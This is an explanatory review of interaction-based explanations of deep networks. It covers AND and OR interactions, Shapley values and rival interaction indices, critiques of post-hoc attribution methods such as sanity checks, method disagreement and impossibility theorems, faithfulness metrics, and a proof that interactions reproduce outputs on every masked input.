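# Can a few interactions between input variables explain a deep network's output?

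## What an interaction between input variables is

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Its parameters, often billions of numbers, do not show why a particular input led to a particular output. Interaction-based explanation tries to explain this for one input at a time by writing the output as a sum of numerical effects, each of which belongs to a set of input variables. One effect might belong to the word "bad", and another to "not" and "bad" together. Much of the work comes from a group led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which holds that a small number of these effects accounts for what a well-trained network does with an input. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, put the number at 10 to 100 for most of the networks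 they examined. The mathematics comes from cooperative game theory and is older than deep learning.

### Masking and the table of outputs

The method needs a single number as the network's output. For a classifier, this is usually the log odds of the input's true class, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability the network gives that class. The log odds are zero at even odds and positive when the network favours the right answer. They have no upper or lower limit, so they suit a sum of effects better than a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1. For language models that write text, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula, with p as the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to each token (word or piece of a word) in the correct continuation.

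An input variable is one unit of the input that can be present or masked, such as a word, a phrase or an image patch. The researcher decides how large to make it. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) worked with three-dimensional scans of 2,500 points each and treated a whole part of the object, such as the front wheel of a motorbike, as one variable.

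Masking a variable means replacing it with a baseline value that stands for its absence. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, list some candidates: a vector of zeros in place of a word's internal representation, a word outside the vocabulary, or the variable's average over the training data. A later section discusses this choice, which affects the results.

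N is the set of all n variables, and v(S) is the output when the variables in S are present and the rest are masked. Each variable is either present or masked, so there are 2^n masked inputs, counting the full input. That is 1,024 for ten words and more than a million for twenty. The method uses only the outputs on these inputs, not the network's weights, layers or neurons.

Take a classifier of film reviews and the phrase "not bad film", whose true class is "positive". The outputs below are invented.

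| Words present | Output v(S) | AND interaction I(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| not | −1 | −1 |
| bad | −3 | −3 |
| film | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| not, bad | 2 | 6 |
| not, film | −0.5 | 0 |
| bad, film | −2.5 | 0 |
| not, bad, film | 2.5 | 0 |

The output of 2.5 on the full phrase corresponds to a probability of about 92% for "positive". With "bad" alone, the probability is about 5%.

### AND interactions

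An AND interaction is an effect added to the output only when every variable in a given set is present. Masking any one of them removes it. Its size follows from the table of outputs:

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

Here |S| is the number of variables in S, and the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself. For a single word, the formula gives the change in output when only that word is present. For "not" and "bad" it gives v(not, bad) − v(not) − v(bad) + v(none), which is 2 + 1 + 3 + 0 = 6. The separate effects of the two words add up to −4, but the output with both present is 2, and the difference of 6 can't be attributed to either word alone. For all three words, the formula takes the full output, subtracts the outputs on the pairs, adds back those on the single words and subtracts the output on nothing. The result is zero because "film"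 adds 0.5 whichever other words are present.

Adding up the interactions of all subsets of S also recovers the output v(S). For "bad film", the sum is −3 for "bad" plus 0.5 for "film", or −2.5, as in the table. The sum excludes the effect of 6 because "not" is missing.

The order of an interaction is the number of variables in it, so a single variable counts as an interaction of order 1. An interaction is salient when its absolute effect exceeds a chosen threshold. Ren, Gao and colleagues set the threshold at 5% of the largest absolute effect for the input. In the example, that is 0.3, so all four non-zero interactions are salient. At 10%, the threshold would be 0.6 and "film" would not be salient.

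### OR interactions

An OR interaction is an effect added to the output when at least one variable in a given set is present, so it disappears only when all of them are masked. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) gives the example "I think this movie is boring and disappointing". Either adjective is enough to make the review negative, whereas "not bad" needs both words for its meaning.

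AND interactions can also express an OR relation, but it takes more of them, which is the practical reason for having both kinds. Suppose the output falls by 2 whether one of the adjectives "boring" and "disappointing" appears or both do. The AND interactions are then −2 for "boring", −2 for "disappointing" and +2 for the pair, which cancels the double counting. An OR relation among k variables takes 2^k − 1 AND interactions of equal magnitude, so five interchangeable adjectives would need 31 AND interactions instead of one OR interaction.

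For any non-empty set S, the OR interaction is

$$I_{\mathrm{OR}}(S)=-\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(N\setminus L)$$

where N∖L is the full set of variables with those in L masked. The calculation begins at the full input and takes variables away, whereas the AND formula begins at nothing and adds them. As *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) points out, an OR interaction is therefore a special AND interaction, with the masked and unmasked states of each variable swapped. The idea has a counterpart in game theory too. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of a Set Function with Applications to Game Theory*, define the dual of v as v(N) − v(N∖S), which here is the amount by which the output falls when S is masked. Applying the AND formula to the dual gives exactly the OR interactions.

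On "not bad film", the OR formula yields 5 for "not", 3 for "bad", 0.5 for "film" and −6 for "not" and "bad" together. These four numbers reproduce all eight outputs, as the four AND interactions do, but "bad" now has a positive effect. This is because the OR formula starts from the full phrase, where removing "bad" lowers the score by 3, while the AND formula starts from an empty phrase, where adding "bad" lowers it by 3. Li and Zhang use both kinds of interaction. They split each output into an AND part and an OR part, and search for the split that minimizes the sum of the absolute effects.

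### The Shapley value and what it hides

The more common way to explain an output is an attribution, which gives each input variable a single importance score. One of the best known is the Shapley value. It is computed by masking all the variables and then restoring them one at a time. A variable's Shapley value is the change in the output when that variable is restored, averaged over all possible orders.

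Three words can be added in six orders. Adding "bad" changes the output by −3 in the three orders where it comes before "not" and by +3 in the three where it comes after, so its average effect is zero. The same procedure gives 2 for "not" and 0.5 for "film", and the three scores add up to 2.5, the output on the full phrase.

These numbers are quicker to calculate from the interactions, because the Shapley value divides each AND interaction's effect equally among its variables. "Bad" keeps its own −3 and receives half of the 6 it shares with "not", for a total of 0. A reader who saw only the attribution would conclude that "bad" does not matter to this classifier, although it takes part in the two largest effects. The arithmetic is correct, but one number per word cannot show an effect that belongs to two words together.

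### Origins in game theory, and rival indices

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953, for games in which players form coalitions and each coalition can earn a certain amount. Hart's *Shapley Value* (2008) describes it as an advance evaluation of a player's prospects in such a game. Explanation methods treat input variables as the players and the network's output as the earnings. The AND interaction also comes from game theory. According to Dehez's *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (2015), John Harsanyi introduced the "dividend" of a coalition in 1959 and showed that dividing every dividend equally among the coalition's members produces the Shapley value. The interaction papers usually cite Harsanyi's later article, *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (1963), and call the AND interaction a Harsanyi dividend. Mathematicians in combinatorics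 call the same quantity the Möbius transform.

Game theorists noticed the problem with "bad" long before anyone applied these tools to neural networks. Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, objected that a player's value measures an average contribution but doesn't show why it is large or small. They proposed a score for every coalition, the Shapley interaction index, which is positive when players gain from cooperating and negative when they interfere with each other.

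Their index is one of several ways to score sets of variables. The Shapley value is the only attribution that meets four conditions: the scores add up to the whole (efficiency), interchangeable variables score the same (symmetry), scores for a sum of two outputs are the sums of the scores (linearity), and a variable that interacts with nothing gets only its own effect (dummy). But many indices meet these conditions once pairs and larger sets also receive scores, as Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Faith-Shap*. Each proposed index therefore drops a condition or adds one, and *SHAP-IQ* (2023) lists the conditions that define each one.

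The indices differ in how they handle effects of a higher order than the user requests. Suppose a network adds 6 to its output only when "take", "it" and "easy" are all present, and the user requests scores for only single words and pairs.

| Index | Each word | Each pair | Sum of these scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Faith-Shap | −1 | 3 | 6 |

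The Shapley interaction index gives every subset of a set of variables a share of that set's effect, but the shares don't have to add up to the effect. The Shapley-Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues leaves low-order effects unchanged and splits each effect above the size limit equally among its subsets of the largest permitted size. Faith-Shap uses weighted least squares to find the scores whose sums come closest to the outputs on all masked inputs, and it requires an exact fit when all variables are present and when none are.

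Both newer proposals came with an example in which an earlier index performs badly. Dhamdhere and colleagues considered a majority vote among three variables, where the Shapley interaction index is zero for every pair even though two votes decide the outcome. Tsai and colleagues built a game with eleven workers in which the Shapley-Taylor index is zero for every worker and every pair, although most teams of intermediate size earn something. The dispute matters less for AND interactions, which have no limit on order. When the limit is raised to n, the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap both equal the AND interactions. The resulting list can contain up to 2^n effects, which nobody could read unless most of them were close to zero.

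Interactions like the one in "not bad" occur in real networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues computed pairwise Shapley-Taylor scores on a hundred test sentences for a network trained on film reviews. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction effect of a negation equalled 0.778 of the total change in the network's score.

### Three claims to keep apart

Papers on interaction-based explanation make three claims that are easy to run together.

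Exact matching is the claim that the full set of interactions reproduces the output on every masked input. In the example, the eight outputs determine the eight effects, and vice versa. Grabisch and colleagues describe this two-way correspondence for any assignment of numbers to sets, so it would also hold for an untrained network or a column of random numbers. A later section gives the proof.

Sparsity is the claim that only a few of the possible interactions are salient. Four of the eight effects in the example are zero, but only because the outputs were invented that way. Whether trained networks are also sparse depends on the networks and their tasks, so establishing it requires either measurements or assumptions about how outputs change under masking. Ren, Li and colleagues prove exact matching but report sparsity as an observation.

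The boldest claim is that interactions describe the network's own computation. Li and Zhang call a set of interactions a faithful explanation of the network's "inference logic" if it reproduces the network's output on every masked input, so exact matching makes the claim true by definition. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) says more cautiously that a non-zero effect means the network's function as a whole is equivalent to one containing an AND relation, even if no single neuron represents it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* treats interactions as the patterns that make up the model's internal logic.

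In the example, one network might contain a unit that detects the phrase "not bad" and adds 6. Another might have no such unit and instead reverse the sign of "bad", from −3 to +3, whenever "not" is present. The two networks work differently inside, but they give the same eight outputs, so they have the same interactions.

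## Why explanations made after training are distrusted

Nobody could tell those two networks apart from their outputs alone. This limitation affects every method that examines only a network's inputs and outputs, and it is one of several reasons to distrust post-hoc explanations, which are explanations of networks that were trained without regard to being explained. Researchers raised most of the doubts between 2018 and 2022, mainly about attributions. Later work has partly answered some of them and raised new ones.

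### Maps that survive the loss of what a network learned

For images, an attribution is usually a saliency map, which highlights the pixels with the highest scores. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. In a separate test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could fit only by memorising each one, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

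Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave almost the same maps whether the weights were learned or random. Their maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and needs no training. The maps did change for GradCAM and for plain gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. The result was mixed for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one. The outline of a bird stayed visible in its map after several blocks of layers were randomised, so someone judging by eye would have missed that the signs of the scores had changed. The rank correlation between the signed scores before and after randomisation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

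*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can distort the outcome of these checks. It repeated them on images containing more than one object, where a network trained to recognise a digit and one trained to recognise a shape should receive different maps. Guided Backpropagation passed this version. Even so, a map that doesn't depend on the network is useless for debugging it, and the test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier and found that the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation was low.

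### Biased classifiers with innocent explanations

LIME and SHAP are widely used attribution methods that alter the input and measure the output. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs on altered copies of one input, and SHAP approximates Shapley values. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that discriminated by race or gender on three crime and credit datasets, and both methods produced explanations that made the classifiers look harmless.

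This matters even when nobody means to deceive, because both methods rely on a network's outputs on altered inputs, which may resemble nothing in its training data. Masking has the same problem. An auditor most needs an explanation when the developer has something to hide, which weakens the reply that few developers would do the deliberate work this deception took. Proposed defences include *SHLIME* (2025).

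### Methods that give different answers

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same output, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One described a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

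The team then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, they compared the eleven words each method scored highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one word in ten appeared at the same position in both lists. On a reoffending dataset with only seven input variables, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods ranked the variables in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Agreement varied more on images. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when the variables were image patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For individual pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was 0.001.

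Different scores need not mean that one method is wrong. LIME reports the slopes of a local approximation, whereas SHAP divides an output among the input variables, and 24 of the 25 interviewees said that the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable. They wanted the methods to agree on which variables matter most and in which direction. In 86% of the responses to a separate survey by Krishna and colleagues, people either settled conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

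*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trained networks so that different explanation methods would give similar results. This reduces the conflicting explanations a user has to deal with, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Two impossibility results

Better methods cannot remove every difficulty, because some limits are mathematical. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who wants to know how the output near a given input depends on one variable. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a slightly higher income would raise the chance of approval.

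Their main theorem covers attributions that are both complete and linear. An attribution is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output on the input x and the average output on a set of baseline inputs:

$$\sum_j \varphi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

Here f is the network, φ_j is the score of variable j, and μ is the distribution of the baseline inputs. Suppose the network is a sum of functions of single variables. An attribution is linear if, for every such network, each variable's score depends only on that variable's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

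The theorem also requires two assumptions. First, the variable must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible networks must include networks that combine any given behaviour inside that neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Networks built from the common ReLU unit can represent every function made of straight-line pieces, so networks of reasonable size meet this second condition for simple questions such as whether the output rises or falls.

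Suppose the user has only the attribution and must decide between two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". Let specificity be the probability of a correct answer when the network has one behaviour, and sensitivity the probability when it has the other, each taken for the least favourable network. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss already achieves this bound, with 0.5 for each.

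For example, suppose two networks each take an applicant's income as their only input, scaled so that the baseline is 0 and the applicant's income is 1. The first network's output rises in a straight line from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant's income, and keeps rising after that. The second network's output rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point, then falls, passing through 1 at the applicant's income. Completeness requires income's score to equal the change in output from the baseline, so the score is 1 in both networks. Yet a higher income would help the applicant under the first network and hurt them under the second.

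The theorem concerns the worst-case network, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether attributions work well on the networks people actually train. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on the images. The team also proved that, for a simple family of polynomials, any complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

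The same work proposes fixing the question first and then querying the network directly. In one example, a user wants to know whether ten pixels of a watermark affect the output. If the output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect an effect over 90% of the time with no false alarms. The theorem does not cover masking, where a variable has only two states, but a similar failure can occur there. For example, "bad" has a Shapley value of zero in "not bad film".

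Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a different result, about ranking variables by their overall importance when some of them are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. Income and the ratio of debt to income are an example. They ask for three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one variable above another whenever the model gives the first a higher importance.
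- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure can produce.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair, which has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of scores that add up.

The theorem assumes that for any two variables in a correlated group, some trained model gives more importance to one and some other model gives more to the other. No ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking must put one of the two variables first, say income ahead of the debt ratio. A stable ranking keeps that order for every model, including one that relies more on the debt ratio, so the ranking is unfaithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant. They also argue that ordinary randomised training satisfies the assumption, although they describe one step of that argument as informal.

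In a survey of 77 public datasets, importance rankings were unstable in 68%. The proposed remedy is to average the importance scores over at least 25 retrained models and to report a tie where two variables are interchangeable, which gives up completeness. A user can instead give up stability and explain one model at a time. That is reasonable for explaining a particular decision, because two retrained models may really rely on different variables, but not for learning what matters in the data.

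The earlier theorem shows that having both completeness and linearity does not help a user answer questions about nearby inputs. Caraker and colleagues mistakenly summarise it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to explaining black box models after training. A perfectly faithful explanation would compute what the model computes, so the model would be unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and a user may not know where. Rudin recommends building models that people can understand from the start and gives possible applications of such models in criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision.

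Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, accept that an explanation loses information but draw a different conclusion. They call perfect faithfulness a "unicorn" and suggest measuring how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and on which inputs. An explanation of a single output can also be true without describing the whole model, because it doesn't have to cover unrelated inputs. Rudin prefers "inherently interpretable" models, but Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the claim of inherent interpretability needs testing too. For example, researchers had treated attention, which language models use to weigh words against each other, as a built-in explanation until several studies questioned whether the weights reflect the model's reasoning.

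The main practical objection to Rudin was that understandable models would perform worse. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, addressed it with Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. They labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts and designed the model so that its score for each word is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder. They also masked words during training, so the model was trained on masked inputs too. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

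This weakens the argument that opaque models must be explained because nothing else performs well enough, but it doesn't help anyone who has to explain an existing network. It also doesn't guarantee that explanations are correct. Madsen and colleagues point out that a variable labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, in which case the label would be misleading even if the variable's numerical contribution were accurate.

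### Why faithfulness has no single test

The word "faithful" appears in all these arguments, usually without an agreed way to measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they could use the nicer-looking explanations to judge when to trust the model, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

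Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness rest on three assumptions. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The two "not bad" networks at the end of the previous section are a counterexample. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The third is that parts of the input contribute independently, which is false for "not bad".

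Even tests that look only at outputs can conflict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compared eight, including infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. As before, v(S) is the output when only the variables in S are present, and N is the full set. Infidelity asks whether the scores predict the effect of masking. With T a randomly drawn set of variables to mask, it is

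$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_T\Big[\Big(\sum_{j\in T}\varphi_j-\big[v(N)-v(N\setminus T)\big]\Big)^2\Big]$$

and lower is better. The general definition allows other changes to the input besides masking. The remaining two tests look at a selected set R, such as the highest-scoring variables:

$$\mathrm{SUFF}=v(N)-v(R),\qquad \mathrm{COMP}=v(N)-v(N\setminus R)$$

Sufficiency is the loss when only R remains, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the loss when R is masked, so higher is better.

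Shanklin and colleagues constructed an output of four variables for which these tests conflict. The output is 20 on the full input, and masking one variable at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. The table compares three attributions, where R is the set of the two highest-scoring variables and infidelity is calculated by masking one variable at a time.

| Attribution | Scores for variables 1 to 4 | R | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
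|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Attribution A matches the four single-variable effects exactly, so its infidelity is zero. But variables 1 and 2 alone give an output of only 1, while variables 2 and 3 alone give 7, so B is better than A on sufficiency. C has the worst infidelity but the best comprehensiveness, because masking variables 3 and 4 together lowers the output by 19. Each attribution comes first on one test, so any two tests rank some pair of attributions in opposite orders, as sufficiency and comprehensiveness do with B and C.

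The conflict arises because the variables do not act independently. If they did, masking variables 3 and 4 together would lower the output by 2 + 1 = 3 rather than 19, and A would come first on all three tests.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the requirement of faithfulness is incomplete, because the user still has to decide what the explanation claims, which altered inputs bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. They examine the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons for the rejection. These notices are meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors or improve their applications, and each purpose affects what an accurate reason has to convey. Li and Zhang make another such choice when they define faithfulness as exact matching.

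Explanations can also be tested by changing a model's internal activity instead of its input. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 Small, a small and now dated language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to score each feature's importance to the probe. They then strengthened 116 features in the language model, one at a time, and measured how its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

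A feature's SHAP importance correlated only weakly with the size of its effect. The rank correlation was 0.256 for a linear probe and 0.279 for a small neural network, both statistically distinguishable from zero. SHAP did not predict the direction of the effects, with correlations of −0.054 and −0.157, neither of them significant. With the neural probe, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed poorly with the measured effects even though they correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80.

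These scores were averages over many reviews. A separate test used individual sentences and switched features off instead of strengthening them. Scores calculated for each sentence predicted direction better than the averages did, though still weakly. Another experiment altered sentences in known ways. The methods identified the affected features well above chance when a sentiment was inserted, but barely above chance when a sentiment word was deleted.

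The low correlations are hard to interpret because Xie and Al-Moubayed applied SHAP to the probes, which classified about three-quarters of reviews correctly, but measured the effects in the language model's own output. Some of the mismatch may therefore be between the probes and the model rather than between SHAP's explanations and the probes.

### What would answer the doubts

The easiest check is to randomise the network's weights, which should change the explanation substantially. The comparison should use signed numbers as well as pictures. Passing this check shows only that the explanation depends on what the network learned. To guard against a network designed to hide a bias, an investigator also needs evidence that the network behaves similarly on masked and ordinary inputs. Training on masked inputs, as Madsen and colleagues did, helps provide that evidence. If the network is already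 trained, the investigator can at least try several baseline values and see whether the conclusions hold.

When two explanations differ, a user can choose between them only if they make testable claims. For example, one further evaluation can refute the claim that masking two particular words together lowers the output by 3, whereas "these two words matter" is too vague to test. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also implies that the user should choose the question before the method, and should compare the explanation's answer with the results of direct queries.

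Anyone with a table of a network's outputs for all 2^n ways of masking n input variables can already look up the effect of any masking. An explanation calculated from masked inputs therefore also has to improve on that table, either by being much shorter or by predicting outputs that nobody has calculated yet. Rudin's objection applies to shorter explanations because whatever they omit may matter, so anyone who claims that a few effects are enough has to report the size of the resulting error.

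An explanation of one network's decision can be correct even if another training run would lead to a different explanation. A claim about what networks in general learn from the data has to hold across several runs, or report ties where the runs disagree. Claims about internal computation need different evidence, either from networks whose workings the experimenter already knows or from interventions on the internal parts that the explanation describes.

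## Theory: interactions reproduce the output on every masked input

AND interactions reproduce a network's output exactly, whichever variables are masked. The short proof works for any table of numbers, so it can't show what a network has learned. Ren, Li and colleagues nevertheless regard the exact match as a guarantee that interactions explain a network faithfully.

### The theorem and its proof

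As before, v(S) is the output when only the variables in S are present, and I(T) is the AND interaction of the set T. The output on the fully masked input is v(∅). For each of the 2^n sets S,

$$v(S)=v(\varnothing)+\sum_{\varnothing\neq T\subseteq S} I(T)$$

The output on a masked input equals v(∅) plus the effect of every set whose variables are all present. For "not bad film", v(∅) is 0. With only "not" and "bad" present, the sum is −1 − 3 + 6 = 2. On the full phrase, it is −1 − 3 + 0.5 + 6 = 2.5. Both results match the table of outputs.

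The interaction of the empty set is v(∅) itself, so the right-hand side is the sum of I(T) over all subsets T of S. Each I(T) is a sum of outputs v(L), one for every subset L of T. The output v(L) is added if the number of variables in T but not in L is even, and subtracted if it is odd. To prove the equality, we add all these sums together and find which outputs do not cancel.

If L is smaller than S, some variable is in S but not in L. The sets T that contain L and lie within S form pairs that differ only in that variable. In each pair, v(L) is added in one set's interaction and subtracted in the other's, so it cancels. For example, v(bad) is added in the interaction of "bad" alone and subtracted in the interaction of "not" and "bad". If L is S itself, the only possible T is S, and v(S) is added in its interaction. The total is therefore v(S).

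Ren, Li and colleagues reach the same result by counting. If S has d variables that L lacks, the signs of v(L) add up to

$$\sum_{m=0}^{d}\binom{d}{m}(-1)^m=(1-1)^d$$

which is 0 unless d = 0, when it is 1. Mathematicians call this way of recovering a table from its signed sums Möbius inversion.

### OR interactions and mixtures of the two

With the masked and unmasked states swapped, the AND formula gives the OR interactions with the opposite sign, as Lou, Yan and colleagues note in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026). The theorem then starts from the full input and subtracts the OR effect of every set whose variables are all masked:

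$$v(S)=v(N)-\sum_{\varnothing\neq T\subseteq N\setminus S} I_{\mathrm{OR}}(T)$$

On the fully masked input, this subtracts every OR effect and leaves v(∅). Starting from v(∅) instead means adding the effect of every set that has at least one variable present:

$$v(S)=v(\varnothing)+\sum_{T\cap S\neq\varnothing} I_{\mathrm{OR}}(T)$$

For "bad film", the OR effects are 3 for "bad", 0.5 for "film" and −6 for the pair "not" and "bad", which is included because "bad" is present. They add up to −2.5, as they should.

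For a mixture of the two kinds, the researcher applies the AND formula to the AND part of each output and the OR formula to the rest. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) adds the two theorems to get

$$v(S)=v(\varnothing)+\sum_{\varnothing\neq T\subseteq S} I_{\mathrm{AND}}(T)+\sum_{T\cap S\neq\varnothing} I_{\mathrm{OR}}(T)$$

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) assigns all of v(∅) to the AND part. Splitting it between the AND and OR parts would give the same total.

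### In what sense the effects are unique

Only one list of AND effects satisfies the theorem for a given table of outputs. The effect of the empty set must be v(∅), and the effect of a single variable must be the change from v(∅) when only that variable is present. The effect of any larger set S must be v(S) minus the sum of the effects of all smaller sets within S, which are already fixed. Ren, Li and colleagues conclude that the AND interaction is "the unique metric" that meets their requirement of faithfulness. But in that requirement they already assume that every effect has an AND trigger. OR interactions also match the outputs exactly and are unique in the same way.

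Mixtures of AND and OR interactions are not unique. The 2^n outputs then have to determine nearly twice as many effects, and every way of splitting the outputs gives an exact match. The rule in Li and Zhang's note on AND-OR interactions, which picks the split with the smallest sum of absolute effects, can leave several splits tied. Here are two lists for "not bad film":

| Effect | List A | List B |
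|---|---|---|
| "not" | 2 | 0 |
| "bad" | 0 | −2 |
| "film" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "not" AND "bad" | 3 | 5 |
| "not" OR "bad" | −3 | −1 |

Both lists reproduce all eight outputs. The absolute effects in each list add up to 8.5, the smallest possible total, compared with 10.5 for the AND interactions alone. But the lists differ on what "bad" does on its own. It has no effect in list A but does have one in list B, where "not" has none.

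In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) accept that AND-OR interactions are only one possible representation of what a network does. They give up exact matching to get a shorter list of interactions. Their method minimizes the sum of the absolute effects while keeping the error on every masked input below a tolerance, which they set at 2% of the average difference between the output on a full input and the output on a fully masked one.

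### What the axioms add

Ren, Li and colleagues also prove that AND interactions satisfy seven axioms from game theory. Four of them are versions of the axioms that uniquely determine the Shapley value among attributions. Efficiency is the theorem with S = N, and linearity holds for interactions as it does for single scores. Under the symmetry axiom, two interchangeable variables have equal interactions with any given set of other variables. Under the dummy axiom, a variable such as "film", which changes the output by the same amount whatever else is present, has no interactions with other variables. The printed condition for the dummy axiom, v(S∪{i}) = v(S) + v({i}), omits v(∅), so it is correct only when v(∅) is zero.

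These four properties make the effects easier to interpret. They are not further evidence for the effects, because they follow from the formula for I(S), which itself follows from exact matching with AND triggers.

The recursive axiom is perhaps the most useful for reading an explanation, because it shows that the interaction of two words measures how much one changes the effect of the other. The interaction of "not" and "bad" equals the effect of "bad" when "not" is present minus its effect when "not" is masked, which is 3 − (−3) = 6 in the example.

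### Fourteen attribution methods as ways of sharing effects

The theorem also helps explain why attribution methods disagree. The Shapley value is the simplest case. Variables appear one at a time in random order, and each variable's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it appears. An interaction among k variables enters the output when the last of them appears. Each of the k variables is equally likely to be last, so on average it receives 1/k of the interaction's effect.

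Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, extended this idea to fourteen methods. They wrote the score of variable i as

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{T\neq\varnothing} w_{i,T}\,I(T)$$

where w_{i,T} is the fraction of the interaction T that the method gives to variable i. The fraction can depend on the network and the input.

The proof by Deng and colleagues uses a Taylor expansion, which expresses a smooth function as a sum of terms. Each term is a constant multiplied by powers of the variables' differences from their baseline values. Masking a variable makes its difference zero and removes every term that contains it. The terms that contain exactly the variables in S are therefore all present when no variable in S is masked and all removed otherwise. Deng and colleagues prove that the sum of these terms is the AND interaction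 of S.

Some methods treat these terms differently even within one interaction. Deng and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition network with a term that multiplies the square of the eye variable by the nose and mouth variables. Integrated Gradients divides the term in proportion to the powers, so the eye receives half and the nose and mouth receive a quarter each. The Shapley value gives each variable a third.

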